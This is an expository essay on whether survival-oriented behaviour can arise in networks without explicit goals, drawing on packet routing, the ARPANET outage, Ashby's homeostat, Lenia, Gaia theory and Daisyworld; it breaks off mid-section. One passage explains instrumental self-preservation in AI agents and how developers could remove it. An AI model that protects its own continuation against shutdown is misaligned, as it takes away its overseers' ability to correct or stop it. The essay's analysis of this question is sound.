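# Can survival-oriented behaviour emerge in adaptive networks that have no explicit goals?

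## What would count as survival-oriented behaviour without a goal?

Survival-oriented behaviour is activity that changes in response to threats in ways that make a system, or a pattern within it, more likely to continue. Animals flee from predators, and wounds close. Biologists trace such behaviour to natural selection, and engineers can design something like it into machines. It is harder to explain in a network of interacting parts that comes to maintain, repair, copy or protect itself although nobody gave it that aim. The network might be a set of connected computers, a population of programs, or a group of AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own). Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, took up such questions in the 1940s. Earth-system scientists, evolutionary theorists and builders of artificial life have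 since proposed their own mechanisms.

Persistence means continuing to exist, whether or not the system does anything to bring that about. A mountain, for example, persists without behaving in any way. Distinguishing persistence from survival-oriented behaviour requires a few concepts from the study of complex systems, and a packet network with a broken cable illustrates most of them.

### A network that routes around a dead link

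Computer networks split data into packets, which machines called routers pass on towards their destinations. *RIP Version 2* (Malkin, 1998) defines the standard for one of the simpler methods routers use to find paths. Each router keeps a table that lists, for every destination, a distance and the neighbour to which packets should go next. Every 30 seconds, the router sends its table to its neighbours, which use it to update their own.

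Suppose that packets can travel from router A to router Z by two paths, A–B–Z and A–C–D–Z, and that each link costs 1. B's table puts Z at distance 1 and C's table puts it at distance 2. A adds the cost of its own link to each figure, compares 2 with 3, and sends its packets to B. In general, if c(i, k) is the cost of the link from router i to its neighbour k, the shortest distance L from i to a destination j is

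L(i, j) = min over k of [ c(i, k) + L(k, j) ].

Now somebody cuts the cable between A and B, and B's updates stop arriving. Because networks sometimes lose single messages, A waits 180 seconds before it marks the route as invalid. C's next update arrives within another 30 seconds, and A adopts the path through C at distance 3. Packets reach Z again within three and a half minutes, without a technician's help.

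This is a small complex adaptive system, meaning it has many interacting parts whose behaviour or connections change in response to what happens to them. *Cyber Defense as a Complex Adaptive System* (2017) takes a very similar definition from the computer scientist John Holland. Some definitions are stricter. Ahmed, Elgazzar and Hegazi, in *An Overview of Complex Adaptive Systems*, require parts that can learn, which might exclude the routers because their tables change but their rules stay fixed. The looser definition is more useful here because it leaves open how much the parts can do.

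Heylighen, Cilliers and Gershenson, in *Complexity and Philosophy*, define a network as a group of systems in which the output of one serves as the input of another. Each part usually interacts with only a few neighbours, as router A does with B and C. The whole may still have emergent properties, which none of its parts has. The path A–C–D–Z is emergent in this sense because no router stores all of it. A's routing table lists only that Z is at distance 3 through C.

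Feedback occurs when the effects of a process influence the process itself. Positive feedback amplifies a change, while negative feedback counteracts it and produces homeostasis when it keeps a variable within bounds. Negative feedback can also overshoot. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes how this happened on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the Internet, when its nodes chose routes by measured delay. If two equal links join two regions and most traffic uses the first, the delay reported for that link rises, every node reacts at once, and nearly all the traffic moves to the second. The delay on the second link then rises and the traffic swings back, so half the capacity between the regions is idle at any moment. The engineers limited the value reported for a link, so that nodes would never treat a busy link as worse than a detour of two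 extra hops over similar links.

An attractor is a state or set of states that a system tends towards and stays near. Its basin is the set of states from which the system tends towards it. The correct routing tables are an attractor. Malkin notes that while the links stay the same, the tables converge on the right distances from any non-negative starting estimates. When a cable is cut, different tables become correct, and the network moves towards them from the old ones.

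However, settling into an attractor is not the same as surviving. If someone cuts every link into Z, the distances to Z in the other routers' tables climb to 16, which the standard treats as infinity, and stay there. The tables are then stable, but Z is unreachable. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) makes the same point about organisms, for which death is also an attractor.

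### Three senses of "no explicit goal"

Some theorists would say that the packet network already has a goal. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, roughly a state that a system can maintain only while energy flows through it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* likewise applies the word to any state of affairs that a control system reaches and maintains despite disturbances. These definitions are reasonable, and they account for goal-directed behaviour without supposing that the future influences the present. But they make "survival without a goal" nearly a contradiction, since any system that reliably restores itself would have its own restoration as a goal. Asking how such behaviour arises therefore requires a narrower term, "explicit goal", which means a target, reward or instruction that is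 represented in the system or that a designer wrote into it.

A system can lack an explicit survival goal in three ways, and writers often slide from one to another.

The first is that nothing in the system represents the goal. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) gives the standard example of an ant colony, which builds complex nests although no ant has the plan. Similarly, the routers in the packet network store distances to destinations, but none stores a variable for "the network is still connected".

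The second is that no designer wrote the goal. The packet network does not meet this condition, because its engineers knew that lines and routers break and wrote the 180-second rule for that reason. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theoretical paper on agency, makes this its main distinction. It contrasts a target that a designer assigns to a machine with an organisation's own bias towards maintaining the conditions on which it depends.

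The third is that the system has an explicit goal, but the goal is something other than survival. A router picks the smallest distance, and an AI agent may have instructions to finish a report. Either might protect itself along the way without being instructed to, but it would still have a goal.

*A simple intelligent adaptive network* (Bai and Li, 2024) illustrates why "without a goal" needs a definition. Bai and Li built a simulated network that accepts or refuses each random addition or loss of a link to steer an overall property, such as how far the network divides into clusters, towards a desired range. The network reached that range even when they forbade 80 per cent of all possible links. They describe such adaptation as serving a "survival goal", but the result is not evidence that survival-oriented behaviour can emerge without a goal, because they programmed the desired range and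 the network compares its state with that range at every step.

Wording can also introduce goals. Heylighen and colleagues describe self-organisation as the spontaneous formation, without any designer, of a structure that "tries to maximize overall fitness". This description still gives the structure an aim. In the same essay, they argue that the parts of such systems have conflicting goals, so the system has no overall optimum to settle in. That is hard to reconcile with a structure that maximises anything. A claim of emergence should identify the mechanism behind the behaviour that "tries" describes.

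### A scale of responses to threat

Survival-oriented behaviour is activity that changes with threats, so we can look for it by varying the threat and observing the responses. These responses can be set out in six steps.

| Step | Example | What to vary | What places a system on this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive persistence | A rock | The force of a blow | No activity changes; the rock holds or breaks |
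| Regulation | A thermostat | The cold coming in through a window | A counteracting response rises and falls with the disturbance |
| Self-repair | A packet network with a dead link | Which part fails | Lost structure or function returns, in different ways for different damage |
| Self-copying | A message that machines pass on to one another | How many copies someone deletes | New copies come from the ones that remain |
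| Active avoidance of removal | A moving pattern in an artificial-life model | Where a hazard lies | The response starts before the hazard reaches the system, and changes direction when the hazard moves |
| Planning against future threats | A town that raises its river wall after a flood forecast | The forecast alone | The response changes although present conditions have not |

The steps rank responses, but a system may show a later response without the earlier ones. For example, a chain letter prompts people to copy it but does not repair anything.

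Regulation counts as survival-oriented only when the system regulates a variable that its own survival depends on. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness* calls survival the primary goal of all goal-directed systems and lists the thermostat among its examples, but a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room and does nothing to prevent its own destruction. This requirement draws on the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's idea of essential variables, which Bai and Li summarise as quantities, such as body temperature or blood oxygen, that must stay within bounds for the organism to live.

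A recent experiment suggests that avoidance does not require a purpose, though it looks like the first step that would. Lenia is an artificial-life model, a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. At every tick the model computes a weighted average of the cells around each cell, and a fixed function converts that average into growth or decay. Some starting arrangements produce blob-like patterns that keep their shape and glide across the grid. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), Cool, Hartl and colleagues blanked out regions of the grid, so that the cells there were left out of every average. A pattern that runs into such a region may dissolve, turn into something else or grow without limit. The researchers sent four kinds of pattern through ten layouts, in 360 starting directions, for 2,000 ticks. Nobody had written a rule for avoidance, but three of the kinds tended to turn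 away from the blank regions or slide along their edges. The fourth died on meeting them.

The team then placed a tiny blank patch at each point of each pattern's body. A patch on the right flank generally turned the pattern left, and a patch on the left flank generally turned it right. Large turns occurred only when the shape was badly distorted during recovery, and recovery then usually took a long time. This suggests that self-repair causes the turning. The disturbance deforms one side, and by the time the pattern regains its shape, it is heading in a different direction. Each cell's average includes cells some distance away, so this process begins before the blank region covers any of the body, and the turn therefore passes the test for avoidance. The dynamics explain the turn without a goal, although Cool and colleagues describe the preservation of form as an apparent "more fundamental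 goal". The fourth pattern is stable when undisturbed but still fails the test, so stability alone is not enough for avoidance.

Planning is harder to establish. *A Matter of Time* points out that a system can be robust, adaptive and self-maintaining even if it mainly restores itself after disturbances. An animal that hoards the same amount of food every autumn, whatever winter is coming, may just have a fixed response to shorter days. To show that a system plans, an observer has to change only the information it has about a future threat and see its preparations change to suit. The threat should preferably be one that neither the system nor its ancestors have met.

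### What it is that survives

Anyone who applies these tests must first say what the system is. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that whether a physical process counts as goal-directed can depend on where one draws the agent's boundary. In a network there are at least three candidates for the system: a part, the whole, and a pattern that moves between parts. One can persist while another fails, as happened on the ARPANET on 27 October 1980. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) reconstructs that incident.

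The ARPANET's nodes shared the state of their lines through short updates, numbered from 0 to 63 and then from 0 again. A node treated update n as later than update m if n was higher by at most 32, or lower by more than 32. It kept the later update, sent it on to all its neighbours and discarded the earlier one. That morning's trouble began when failing hardware apparently dropped single bits from an update numbered 44, producing two more versions numbered 40 and 8. Under the rule, 44 is later than 40, 40 is later than 8, and 8 is later than 44. Each version could therefore replace one of the others, and the three circulated without end.

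For several hours the network was close to unusable, although its parts mostly worked. A restarted node ran well until the engineers reconnected it and its neighbours sent it the bad updates again. The pattern kept spreading while the network as a whole failed, even though node 50, which had issued the original update, was off the network at the time. The engineers ended the outage by patching the nodes one by one to ignore anything from node 50. Restarting every node at the same moment would also have worked, because no copy of the bad updates would have remained.

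The updates belong on the self-copying step. Their copying even responded to loss, because a node resent an update if a neighbour did not return it within about a tenth of a second. The engineers added that rule to spread news of the network reliably. Three faulty messages kept being copied endlessly as a by-product, meaning an effect that helps a system (here, the pattern) but does not explain why its cause is there.

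The reverse case, in which the whole lasts longer than its parts, was routine on the same network. Rosen noted in another document that operators could add, remove or move nodes at will, and the routing adapted without manual changes to the tables.

### Protection as a means and as an end

Two further terms apply to systems that do more than persist. Instrumental self-preservation means protecting one's own existence because doing so serves another goal. For example, an agent that must deliver a report tomorrow has a reason to keep running until then, whatever the report is about. If the goal no longer depends on the agent's survival, that reason disappears. How far this argument extends is discussed later.

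An intrinsic drive is a tendency to continue existing that does not depend on any further goal. It would remain after the system had finished its task or another agent had taken over the work. Theorists disagree about what would make such a drive the system's own rather than a mechanism that somebody installed.

The distinction matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because the remedy depends on where the behaviour comes from. Developers can address instrumental self-preservation by changing the goal or by making sure that shutdown does not obstruct it. An intrinsic drive would persist after both changes, so developers would have to find and alter the drive itself. If a pattern lasts only because of how the parts interact, there is no goal to correct. The ARPANET engineers could have inspected every node without finding an instruction to keep the three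 updates circulating. As a simple first fix, they planned to change the rule for comparing numbers from "higher by at most 32" to "higher by less than 32". Rosen thought that the network also needed a more general way to detect any high-priority process that was consuming too many resources.

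## Can a system become better at lasting without reproducing?

Natural selection can explain survival-oriented behaviour in animals and plants because individuals whose traits help them survive leave more offspring, which inherit those traits. A computer network or a planet has no offspring, and often there is only one of its kind. If such a system becomes better at withstanding damage, the explanation cannot rely on inheritance.

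### Ashby's argument

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist as well as a cybernetician, thought that a kind of selection goes on in every machine. Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, made the case for determinate systems, in which the present state fixes the next one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces the central passage, which has four steps:

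1. Systems in general go to equilibrium, a state (or a cycle of states) that they do not leave by themselves.
2. Most of a system's possible states are not equilibria.
3. A system that runs for long enough therefore passes from a large number of possible states to a small number.
4. This is selection in a purely objective sense, because the system rejects some states by leaving them and retains others by staying in them.

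If a system has 100 possible states and only three of them are equilibria, it ends in one of those three wherever it starts. Now suppose the system is large enough to contain both an object and its surroundings. Anything that is still there after a long time must be able to withstand those surroundings, or it would have turned into something else. It looks well adapted to an observer who arrives late. Ashby concluded that every isolated determinate system with unchanging laws will develop "organisms" adapted to their environments.

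Ashby took the reasoning further in a summary that appears in Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. When a large system settles region by region, each settled region is exceptionally resistant to local events, and anyone who looks inside will find parts "co-ordinated in their defence against disturbance". This closely describes survival-oriented behaviour, and he reached it without assuming the system had a goal.

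The argument is almost a truism, which makes it hard to refute but limits what follows from it. Shalizi objects that Ashby's "every" is too strong because some systems never settle. Certain chaotic systems that conserve energy wander through nearly all their possible states, with none more likely than another. In his four steps, Ashby also doesn't distinguish recovery from a stable failure, such as routing tables that have settled with a destination cut off, or say how long the search for an equilibrium takes.

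### The homeostat

In the late 1940s Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate this kind of selection. It has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit sends the other three an electric current proportional to the angle its magnet has turned from the centre, and the currents it receives turn its own magnet. Each incoming current passes through one component that sets its direction and another that sets its strength. With some settings the magnets return to the centre after someone pushes one aside, while with others even a small push makes them swing away faster and faster.

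A stepping switch in each unit can replace some of these settings. Ashby took the values for its 25 positions from a printed table of random numbers. Four switches give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position. The switch keeps moving at regular intervals until the magnet comes back.

*A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes the design as a double feedback loop. The inner loop counteracts small disturbances. The outer loop monitors the essential variables, here the magnets' angles, and rewires the machine at random when one crosses its upper or lower limit. Ashby called a system with both loops "ultrastable".

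In one test, Ashby let a single unit of the homeostat act on itself, then reversed the connection by hand so that the magnet ran away from the centre. The first new switch position the unit tried happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before a fourth worked. An ordinary automatic pilot with its controls connected backwards would increase an aeroplane's roll until the plane crashed. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but would try other connections once the roll crossed the limit.

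In another test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a thin glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the homeostat. The magnets became unstable, and the switches moved until they reached settings that kept the magnets stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the settings suited the conditions in which the search had stopped and failed in others.

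He also "trained" the machine to move its second magnet in the opposite direction to the first. Whenever a push on the first magnet made the second move in the same direction, he punished the machine by forcing the third magnet to an extreme position, which set the switches going. After two punishments the second magnet moved in the opposite direction, and it continued to do so in later tests.

The homeostat shows that blind changes in wiring can produce suitable behaviour if something stops the changes at the right moment. It does not show that this can happen without an explicit goal, because Ashby built a target range into the machine when he chose the 45-degree limits and added a relay that responds to them. His general argument does not depend on a relay, since an unstable arrangement breaks down whether or not anything detects the instability.

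Blind search also slows as a system grows. *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, by Battle, describes a computer simulation of a robot with a homeostat inside, in which the search took longer when there were more units. For illustration, if every unit must find a suitable setting at the same moment, and each does so half the time, four units need 16 trials on average and forty need about a trillion.

Ashby doubted that such a machine organises itself. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), he asked whether a machine could be fully determinate and still reorganise itself spontaneously. According to Shalizi, he answered that its organisation can at least appear to change if some of its variables move in jumps. By 1962 he was blunter about a change from a bad way of behaving to a good one, writing that "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense" (quoted in *More on self-organisation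 varieties*).

Ashby defined a system's organisation as the rule that takes each of its states to the next. If the rule appears to change with the system's state, the observer has left out part of the rule. If something outside the system changes the rule, the system has not organised itself. A part can appear to organise itself only inside a larger whole. The homeostat's magnets appear to do so because the switches rewire them, but the magnets and switches together follow one rule throughout. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of Ashby's paper, notes that Ashby attributed all the machine's adaptive novelty to the random resetting, and none to an innate tendency to reorganise.

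Gershenson and Heylighen add in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* that a system may seem to organise itself at one level of description and disorganise itself at another. A claim that a network has made itself more durable should therefore state which part changed and what changed it.

### Time spent and odds of entry

Suppose a system has three possible arrangements, A, B and C, which last 1, 10 and 100 steps on average. Whenever one breaks down, the system enters any of the three with equal probability. One visit to each takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 steps on average, so the system spends about 1 per cent of its time in A, 9 per cent in B and 90 per cent in C.

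An observer who checks the system at a random moment will probably find it in C, but only because C lasts longer than A or B. Two out of three entries lead to A or B, so finding C often doesn't show that the system is good at finding durable arrangements.

The system does not get better at lasting as it runs, either. The chance of finding it in C starts at one in three and climbs to 90 per cent within roughly a hundred steps, as the system leaves A and B and gets stuck in C. The chance then stays at that level however long the system runs. Each time C breaks down, the chance that C comes next is still one in three, and the next arrangement lasts 37 steps on average, as the first one did.

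Earth-system scientists have proposed this kind of process as a possible explanation for why the Earth has stayed habitable for so long. In 1974, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed what became known as the Gaia hypothesis, that life regulates the atmosphere in ways that keep the planet fit for life. Critics asked how a planet could have acquired this ability. Timothy Lenton and colleagues answered with sequential selection, in which one system passes through a series of arrangements and the stable ones last longest.

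In *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, Lenton (2025) accepts that, as the example illustrates, if each collapse wipes out every trace of earlier arrangements, a system can find stability repeatedly but has no overall tendency to become more stable. To become more stable over time, it needs some memory, by which he means only that parts or properties of the system carry over from one arrangement to the next.

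### What memory adds

Suppose each breakdown of the three-arrangement system leaves some useful parts intact, and this raises the chance of entering C from one-third to two-thirds, with A and B sharing the rest equally. The next arrangement then lasts about 68 steps on average instead of 37, so the system has become better at lasting without having offspring or rivals.

Whether real systems carry over the useful parts, rather than the faults, is a separate matter. Lenton's reason for expecting improvement on average comes from statistical physics. A system's macro-state is its overall condition, such as a planet's mean temperature and total plant growth. A micro-state is one exact arrangement of the parts. The entropy S of a macro-state is the logarithm of the number W of micro-states that produce it:

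S = log W.

Lenton takes his illustration from Rudy Arthur and Arwen Nicholson, who imagine a gas molecule moving at random through a row of connected boxes, each larger than the one before. If the boxes have 1, 10 and 100 positions, the molecule spends equal time in every position in the long run, so it is in the largest box for 100/111, or about 90 per cent, of the time. Leaving the largest box takes longer because only a few of its positions lie next to the opening. In an entropic ratchet like this one, random movement tends to take the molecule to the box with the most positions and keep it there longest.

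With a fixed set of boxes, the trend stops once the molecule has spread out. Lenton argues that life differs from the molecule because it can build larger boxes. A new form of photosynthesis or a better way to recycle nutrients allows more organisms to live, of more kinds and in more combinations. Life can also shrink its box, for example by helping to freeze the planet over, but he expects it to spend less time in such states.

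The clearest demonstration he reports is the Tangled Nature model, a computer simulation in which individuals of many species are born, die and mutate at random while the species help or harm one another. In recent versions, the species can also raise or lower the number of individuals the environment supports. The model usually settles into a core of a few abundant species that benefit each other, surrounded by many rare ones. Cores that damage the environment support fewer individuals and are easier to disrupt.

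Occasionally a mutation produces a species that disrupts the core. It may exploit the core as a parasite until the core collapses, or it may cooperate with some members and force the rest to rearrange. An abrupt "quake" follows, lasting until a new core forms. Later quakes start from a more diverse collection of species, so there are more ways to assemble a productive core, and a new species needs a rarer set of features to disrupt it. On average, population and diversity rise, the environment improves and quakes become less frequent. The upward trend does not occur without mutation. External shocks sometimes destroy everything, but they generally help more stable cores form.

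The individuals in this model reproduce, though the community does not. Reproduction among the parts is apparently not essential, because Lenton cites similar behaviour in a model of a magnetic field gradually penetrating a superconductor. He suggests that such systems need a varied collection of things that keep their properties for a while and a random source of new variation.

Bigger and more varied systems don't necessarily last longer. A large population makes chance fluctuations less likely to wipe out the Tangled Nature community, but a larger computer network may give a fault more machines to reach, as when three faulty messages occupied the whole ARPANET. Lenton describes his result as an average tendency, with backward steps and occasional extinction, and he does not take the models as proof that the mechanism works in nature.

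### Selection by survival alone

In 2014 the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle proposed that natural selection could act on things that neither reproduce nor compete, so long as some last longer than others. In this process, called persistence selection, a population shifts towards durable members because the rest disappear.

Suppose that half of 1,000 systems have a 10 per cent risk of failing in each period, the other half have a 1 per cent risk, and none are replaced when they fail. After t periods, the expected numbers remaining are 500 × 0.90ᵗ fragile systems and 500 × 0.99ᵗ durable ones.

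| Periods elapsed | Fragile systems left | Durable systems left | Durable share | Average risk of failure in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 174 | 452 | 72% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 61 | 409 | 87% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 3 | 303 | 99% | 1.1% |

The failure rate falls by more than half in 20 periods, even though none of the systems has changed. Someone who recorded only that rate might suppose that the systems were learning to protect themselves.

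Durable systems also need not respond to threats. When granite weathers, the feldspar and mica dissolve, while the more resistant quartz remains as beach sand. A grain of quartz and a network that repairs itself would do equally well in the table if each had a 1 per cent risk of failing. Persistence selection therefore produces survival-oriented behaviour only if some systems already have it, and only to the extent that it makes them last longer than merely tough ones.

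Doolittle's full proposal also assumes that the systems can change during their lives. A system that survives longer has more time to acquire another change that helps it last. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) therefore proposes adding differential persistence to the usual conditions for natural selection and treating a thing's resemblance to its earlier self as a form of inheritance.

His example is a chemostat, a vessel in which biologists keep a population of cells at constant density. A mutation makes some cells differ from one another in the temperature at which they grow best. While the vessel stays at one temperature, those cells do worse than their neighbours. But if the temperature fluctuates, their clone (one ancestor cell and all its descendants) may outlast more uniform clones. The clone itself does not reproduce, although its cells do. It only lasts or dies out, and its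 variety helps it last.

Doolittle makes the same case for a clade, a single ancestral species and all its descendants. Everything now alive on Earth belongs to one clade. He argues that this clade was also once part of a population, because its founder must have had competitors whose lines died out.

### Cumulative selection

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, draws a line between filtering a fixed set of things and building improvements on one another. He compares the simplest version of Doolittle's proposal to a column of ever finer sieves. Only the smallest beads reach the bottom, but no bead has become smaller. For selection to be cumulative, he requires three conditions of a system:

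1. Its features vary randomly over time.
2. Some of its states persist longer than others.
3. The persistence of its current state is similar to that of its recent states.

The third condition is a more exact version of memory. A change that makes the system less persistent soon gives way to another, while one that makes it more persistent lasts and becomes the starting point for later changes. The three-arrangement system with complete resets meets the first two conditions but not the third.

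How much this matters becomes clear from a puzzle that Arthur adapts from the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Karen Neander. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and somebody spins them once a second until they spell a certain phrase. If every wheel spins every time, the expected wait is 26²³ seconds, or about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, the wait is about a minute and a half. Even if the letters must come right one at a time in a fixed order, it is only about ten minutes. For a phrase of L letters from an alphabet of b, the expected numbers of spins are roughly

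- b^L, if nothing carries over;
- b × L, if correct letters stay and must arrive in order;
- b × (ln L + 0.58), if correct letters stay and may arrive in any order.

There is only one lock throughout, so the speed does not come from competition or copying. Without memory, even a huge number of attempts achieves little. A billion random spins will match a phrase of about six letters, and a billion locks with a billion spins each will match only about twelve. Arthur uses this to reject the view that the Earth is just a lucky planet among very many.

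The puzzle assumes that correct letters stay put, but a real system needs something to keep them in place. Arthur lets them slip at some rate and shows that above a critical rate the search is no better than blind search. He answers the complaint that the phrase is a goal known in advance by saying that it stands for whatever lasts in given surroundings, and that real surroundings offer many such possibilities. That is a fair reply about the speed of the search, but the puzzle cannot show that a given network has a path of small improvements leading to self-protection.

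Pando, a quaking aspen whose single root system has sent up a whole grove of trunks, is a natural example of a system that can become better at lasting without reproducing. The grove covers about 40 hectares, and new trunks come up within 30 or 40 metres of old ones. Trunks in good soil live longer, and new trunks near them come up in the same good soil, so the grove thickens there. If new trunks could appear anywhere, it would be a matter of luck whether each one came up in good soil.

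Arthur does not expect cumulative selection to make things more complicated in general. Fish that live in caves lose their sight, and some organisms shed parts of their genomes, because the simpler form persists better. A network under the same kind of selection might likewise lose its repair mechanisms if they use more resources than they save.

### Function and by-product

The philosophers Hermida and Okasha (2025) accept much of this in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, but they reject using it to explain the Earth's habitability. To explain why, they first distinguish functions from by-products. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait evolved or why it has lasted. The male bird of paradise's dance spread because it attracts mates, so attracting mates is its function. The dance also attracts predators, but that is a by-product, because the dance spread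 despite it.

A by-product can also appear at a different level from its cause. Earthworms burrow for their own benefit, but their burrowing aerates the soil, which increases the diversity of plants around them. Biologists used to dismiss the Gaia hypothesis by arguing that living things may well help keep the planet habitable, but only as a by-product of what they do for other reasons. The flowers' effect on a planet's temperature in models such as Daisyworld is also a by-product, because selection acts on the flowers and never on planets.

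Hermida and Okasha think this dismissal is too quick. A by-product of selection among individuals can acquire a function at a higher level if selection also acts there. Suppose that in some species natural selection favours animals that move away from their birthplace, perhaps because doing so avoids inbreeding. Those species come to occupy wider areas. If species with wide ranges are then less likely to die out, a wide range has a function for the species, even though it arose as a side effect of behaviour that benefited individuals.

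They also need a way to tell selection at the higher level from the effects of selection at the lower level. If grey squirrels find food better than red ones and drive them to extinction, one species outlasts the other, but only because its members outcompeted the other's. Biologists call this species sorting. Selection would act at the species level if sexual species outlasted asexual ones because their genetic variety helped them cope with sudden change. In both cases, a feature of the species covaries with its survival. The test is whether selection among individuals explains that covariance, as it does for the squirrels but not in the example of sexual reproduction.

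By that test, persistence selection is real, as Hermida and Okasha say. If some members of a population have properties that help them survive, those properties become more common, and selection explains why. This explanation doesn't require reproduction or competition, but it does require a population whose members differ.

### One system and no population

Hermida and Okasha explain the requirement with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every child in a certain school class is good at music, perhaps because each had intensive lessons from an early age, or perhaps because the class admits only children who pass a difficult music exam. The lessons would be a transformational explanation, which describes how individuals changed, in this case why these particular children are musical when they might not have been. The exam would be a variational explanation, which describes how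 a population came to have certain members, here why the class contains these children rather than others.

Natural selection explains why a population contains individuals of one kind rather than another. It can do so even when only one individual is left, since selection might explain why the survivor is of that kind. Sequential selection on the Earth instead describes how a single biosphere, with no competitors, came to have certain feedbacks that it might have lacked. Hermida and Okasha conclude that this explanation is transformational, meaning that it explains how one thing changed, and that there are therefore no adaptations at the level of the whole planet.

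The Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary theory, puts the point compactly. Let z be some property of each member of a population, and let w be 1 if the member survives a period and 0 if it does not. The average of z among the survivors then differs from the earlier average by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄,

where the bars mark averages over the original population. The first term measures selection, and the second measures change within the members that survive. In the table of 1,000 systems no member changes, so the second term is zero and selection does all the work. For a single system the covariance is zero, and any improvement has to come from the second term.

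A second difficulty is that a single lineage's survival cannot show why it survived. The lineage may acquire a change that improves its chances and then survive for some other reason. Similarly, if a coin slightly biased towards heads is tossed once and lands heads, that toss cannot show whether the bias made the difference. Hermida and Okasha regard the planetary hypothesis as "empirically inscrutable" to the extent that it rests on sequential selection.

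The earlier figures show how much a population helps. If a change cuts a system's risk of failure from 10 per cent per period to 1 per cent, about 82 per cent of systems with the change survive 20 periods, against 12 per cent without it. If the change never destroys a system that would otherwise have lasted, about 12 of every 82 survivors would have survived without it and the other 70 owe their survival to it. Nobody could tell which group a particular survivor belongs to. With only one system, nobody could measure the two percentages either.

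One possible answer is that the Earth's biosphere did belong to a population. Doolittle suggests that several independent forms of life may have competed on the early Earth. Biospheres on different planets might also form a population, in which some last longer than others. Hermida and Okasha reply that any early rivals died out before most of the relevant features of the biosphere appeared. Selection among planets would explain why durable biospheres become common in the universe, but not how the Earth's biosphere acquired its regulation. They also doubt that selection among chemical cycles, such as the nitrogen cycle, can explain this, because it is often unclear which cycles are competing versions of one another and which work together.

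### Whether the label matters

Lenton replies that he cares about what the process can explain and does not mind what people call it. He agrees that a single biosphere cannot evolve by natural selection at its own level. But the second term of the Price equation can be split into selection and change among the parts one level down. An apparent change in a single system may therefore be ecosystems or nutrient cycles within it displacing one another. Arthur defends the word "selection" more directly, arguing that a person can select a dish from a single menu.

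Lenton's reply seems sufficient on the question of whether a network can come to last longer. Hermida and Okasha themselves say that transformational explanations can be good science and that sequential selection makes sense. Their argument rules out going from "this feature helps the network last" to "the network has this feature because it helps the network last", unless someone can show what kept the feature in place.

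Whatever label is used, the Earth's history has not settled whether the entropic ratchet operates. If it does, major reorganisations of the biosphere should become rarer with time, a trend that should otherwise be absent. Lenton finds that new kinds of metabolism accumulated quickly at first and then more slowly, as the ratchet predicts, but he cannot say whether stability increased, partly because the oldest rocks are missing and the rate of outside shocks has changed. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton, Okasha and colleagues, 2025) summarises a similar result from a genetic study by Moody and colleagues. Metabolic evolution was apparently faster early on, but several aspects of the record fit more than one model of how the biosphere evolved.

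Other planets might eventually supply the missing population. Stars like the Sun grow brighter with age, so the zone in which a lifeless planet could have liquid water moves outwards. Lenton predicts that if biospheres tend to stabilise themselves, astronomers should find a surplus of inhabited planets near the inner edge of that zone, or even closer to the star, where planets would have become too hot without life.

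Researchers can rerun a simulated or laboratory network, which they cannot do with the Earth. They can start the same network a thousand times, erase what carries over between its arrangements in half the runs, and compare how long the later arrangements last.

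## Can parts that serve only themselves keep a whole network stable?

Sequential selection can explain why a stable arrangement has lasted, but not how it stays stable when conditions change. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins raised this problem with the Gaia hypothesis in the early 1980s. They argued that organisms could regulate a planet only by planning ahead or by making sacrifices for the common good. Plants and microbes cannot plan, and natural selection favours cheats that enjoy a benefit without contributing to it. Lovelock answered with Daisyworld, an imaginary planet whose flowers keep the temperature nearly steady simply because some grow faster than others.

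### A planet with two kinds of flower

*Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) sets out the equations for Daisyworld, a planet orbiting a star that slowly brightens. Its only plants are black and white daisies, and temperature alone determines how fast they grow. Their colours matter because they determine albedo, the fraction of sunlight a surface reflects. Black daisies have an albedo of 0.25, bare ground 0.5 and white daisies 0.75.

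The model has four main equations:

- Growth: β = 1 − 0.003265 (22.5 − T)². The growth rate β is highest, at 1, when a daisy's own patch is at 22.5 °C, and falls to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C.
- Cover: dα/dt = α (xβ − γ). Here α is the fraction of the planet that one colour covers, x is the fraction that is bare, and γ is the death rate, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3.
- Energy balance: σ (Tₑ + 273)⁴ = SL (1 − A). The planet radiates as much heat as it absorbs. Tₑ is its overall temperature, A its average albedo, L the brightness of the star, and σ and S are constants.
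- Local temperature: Tᵢ = Tₑ + 20 (A − Aᵢ). A patch whose albedo Aᵢ is below the average is warmer than the planet as a whole.

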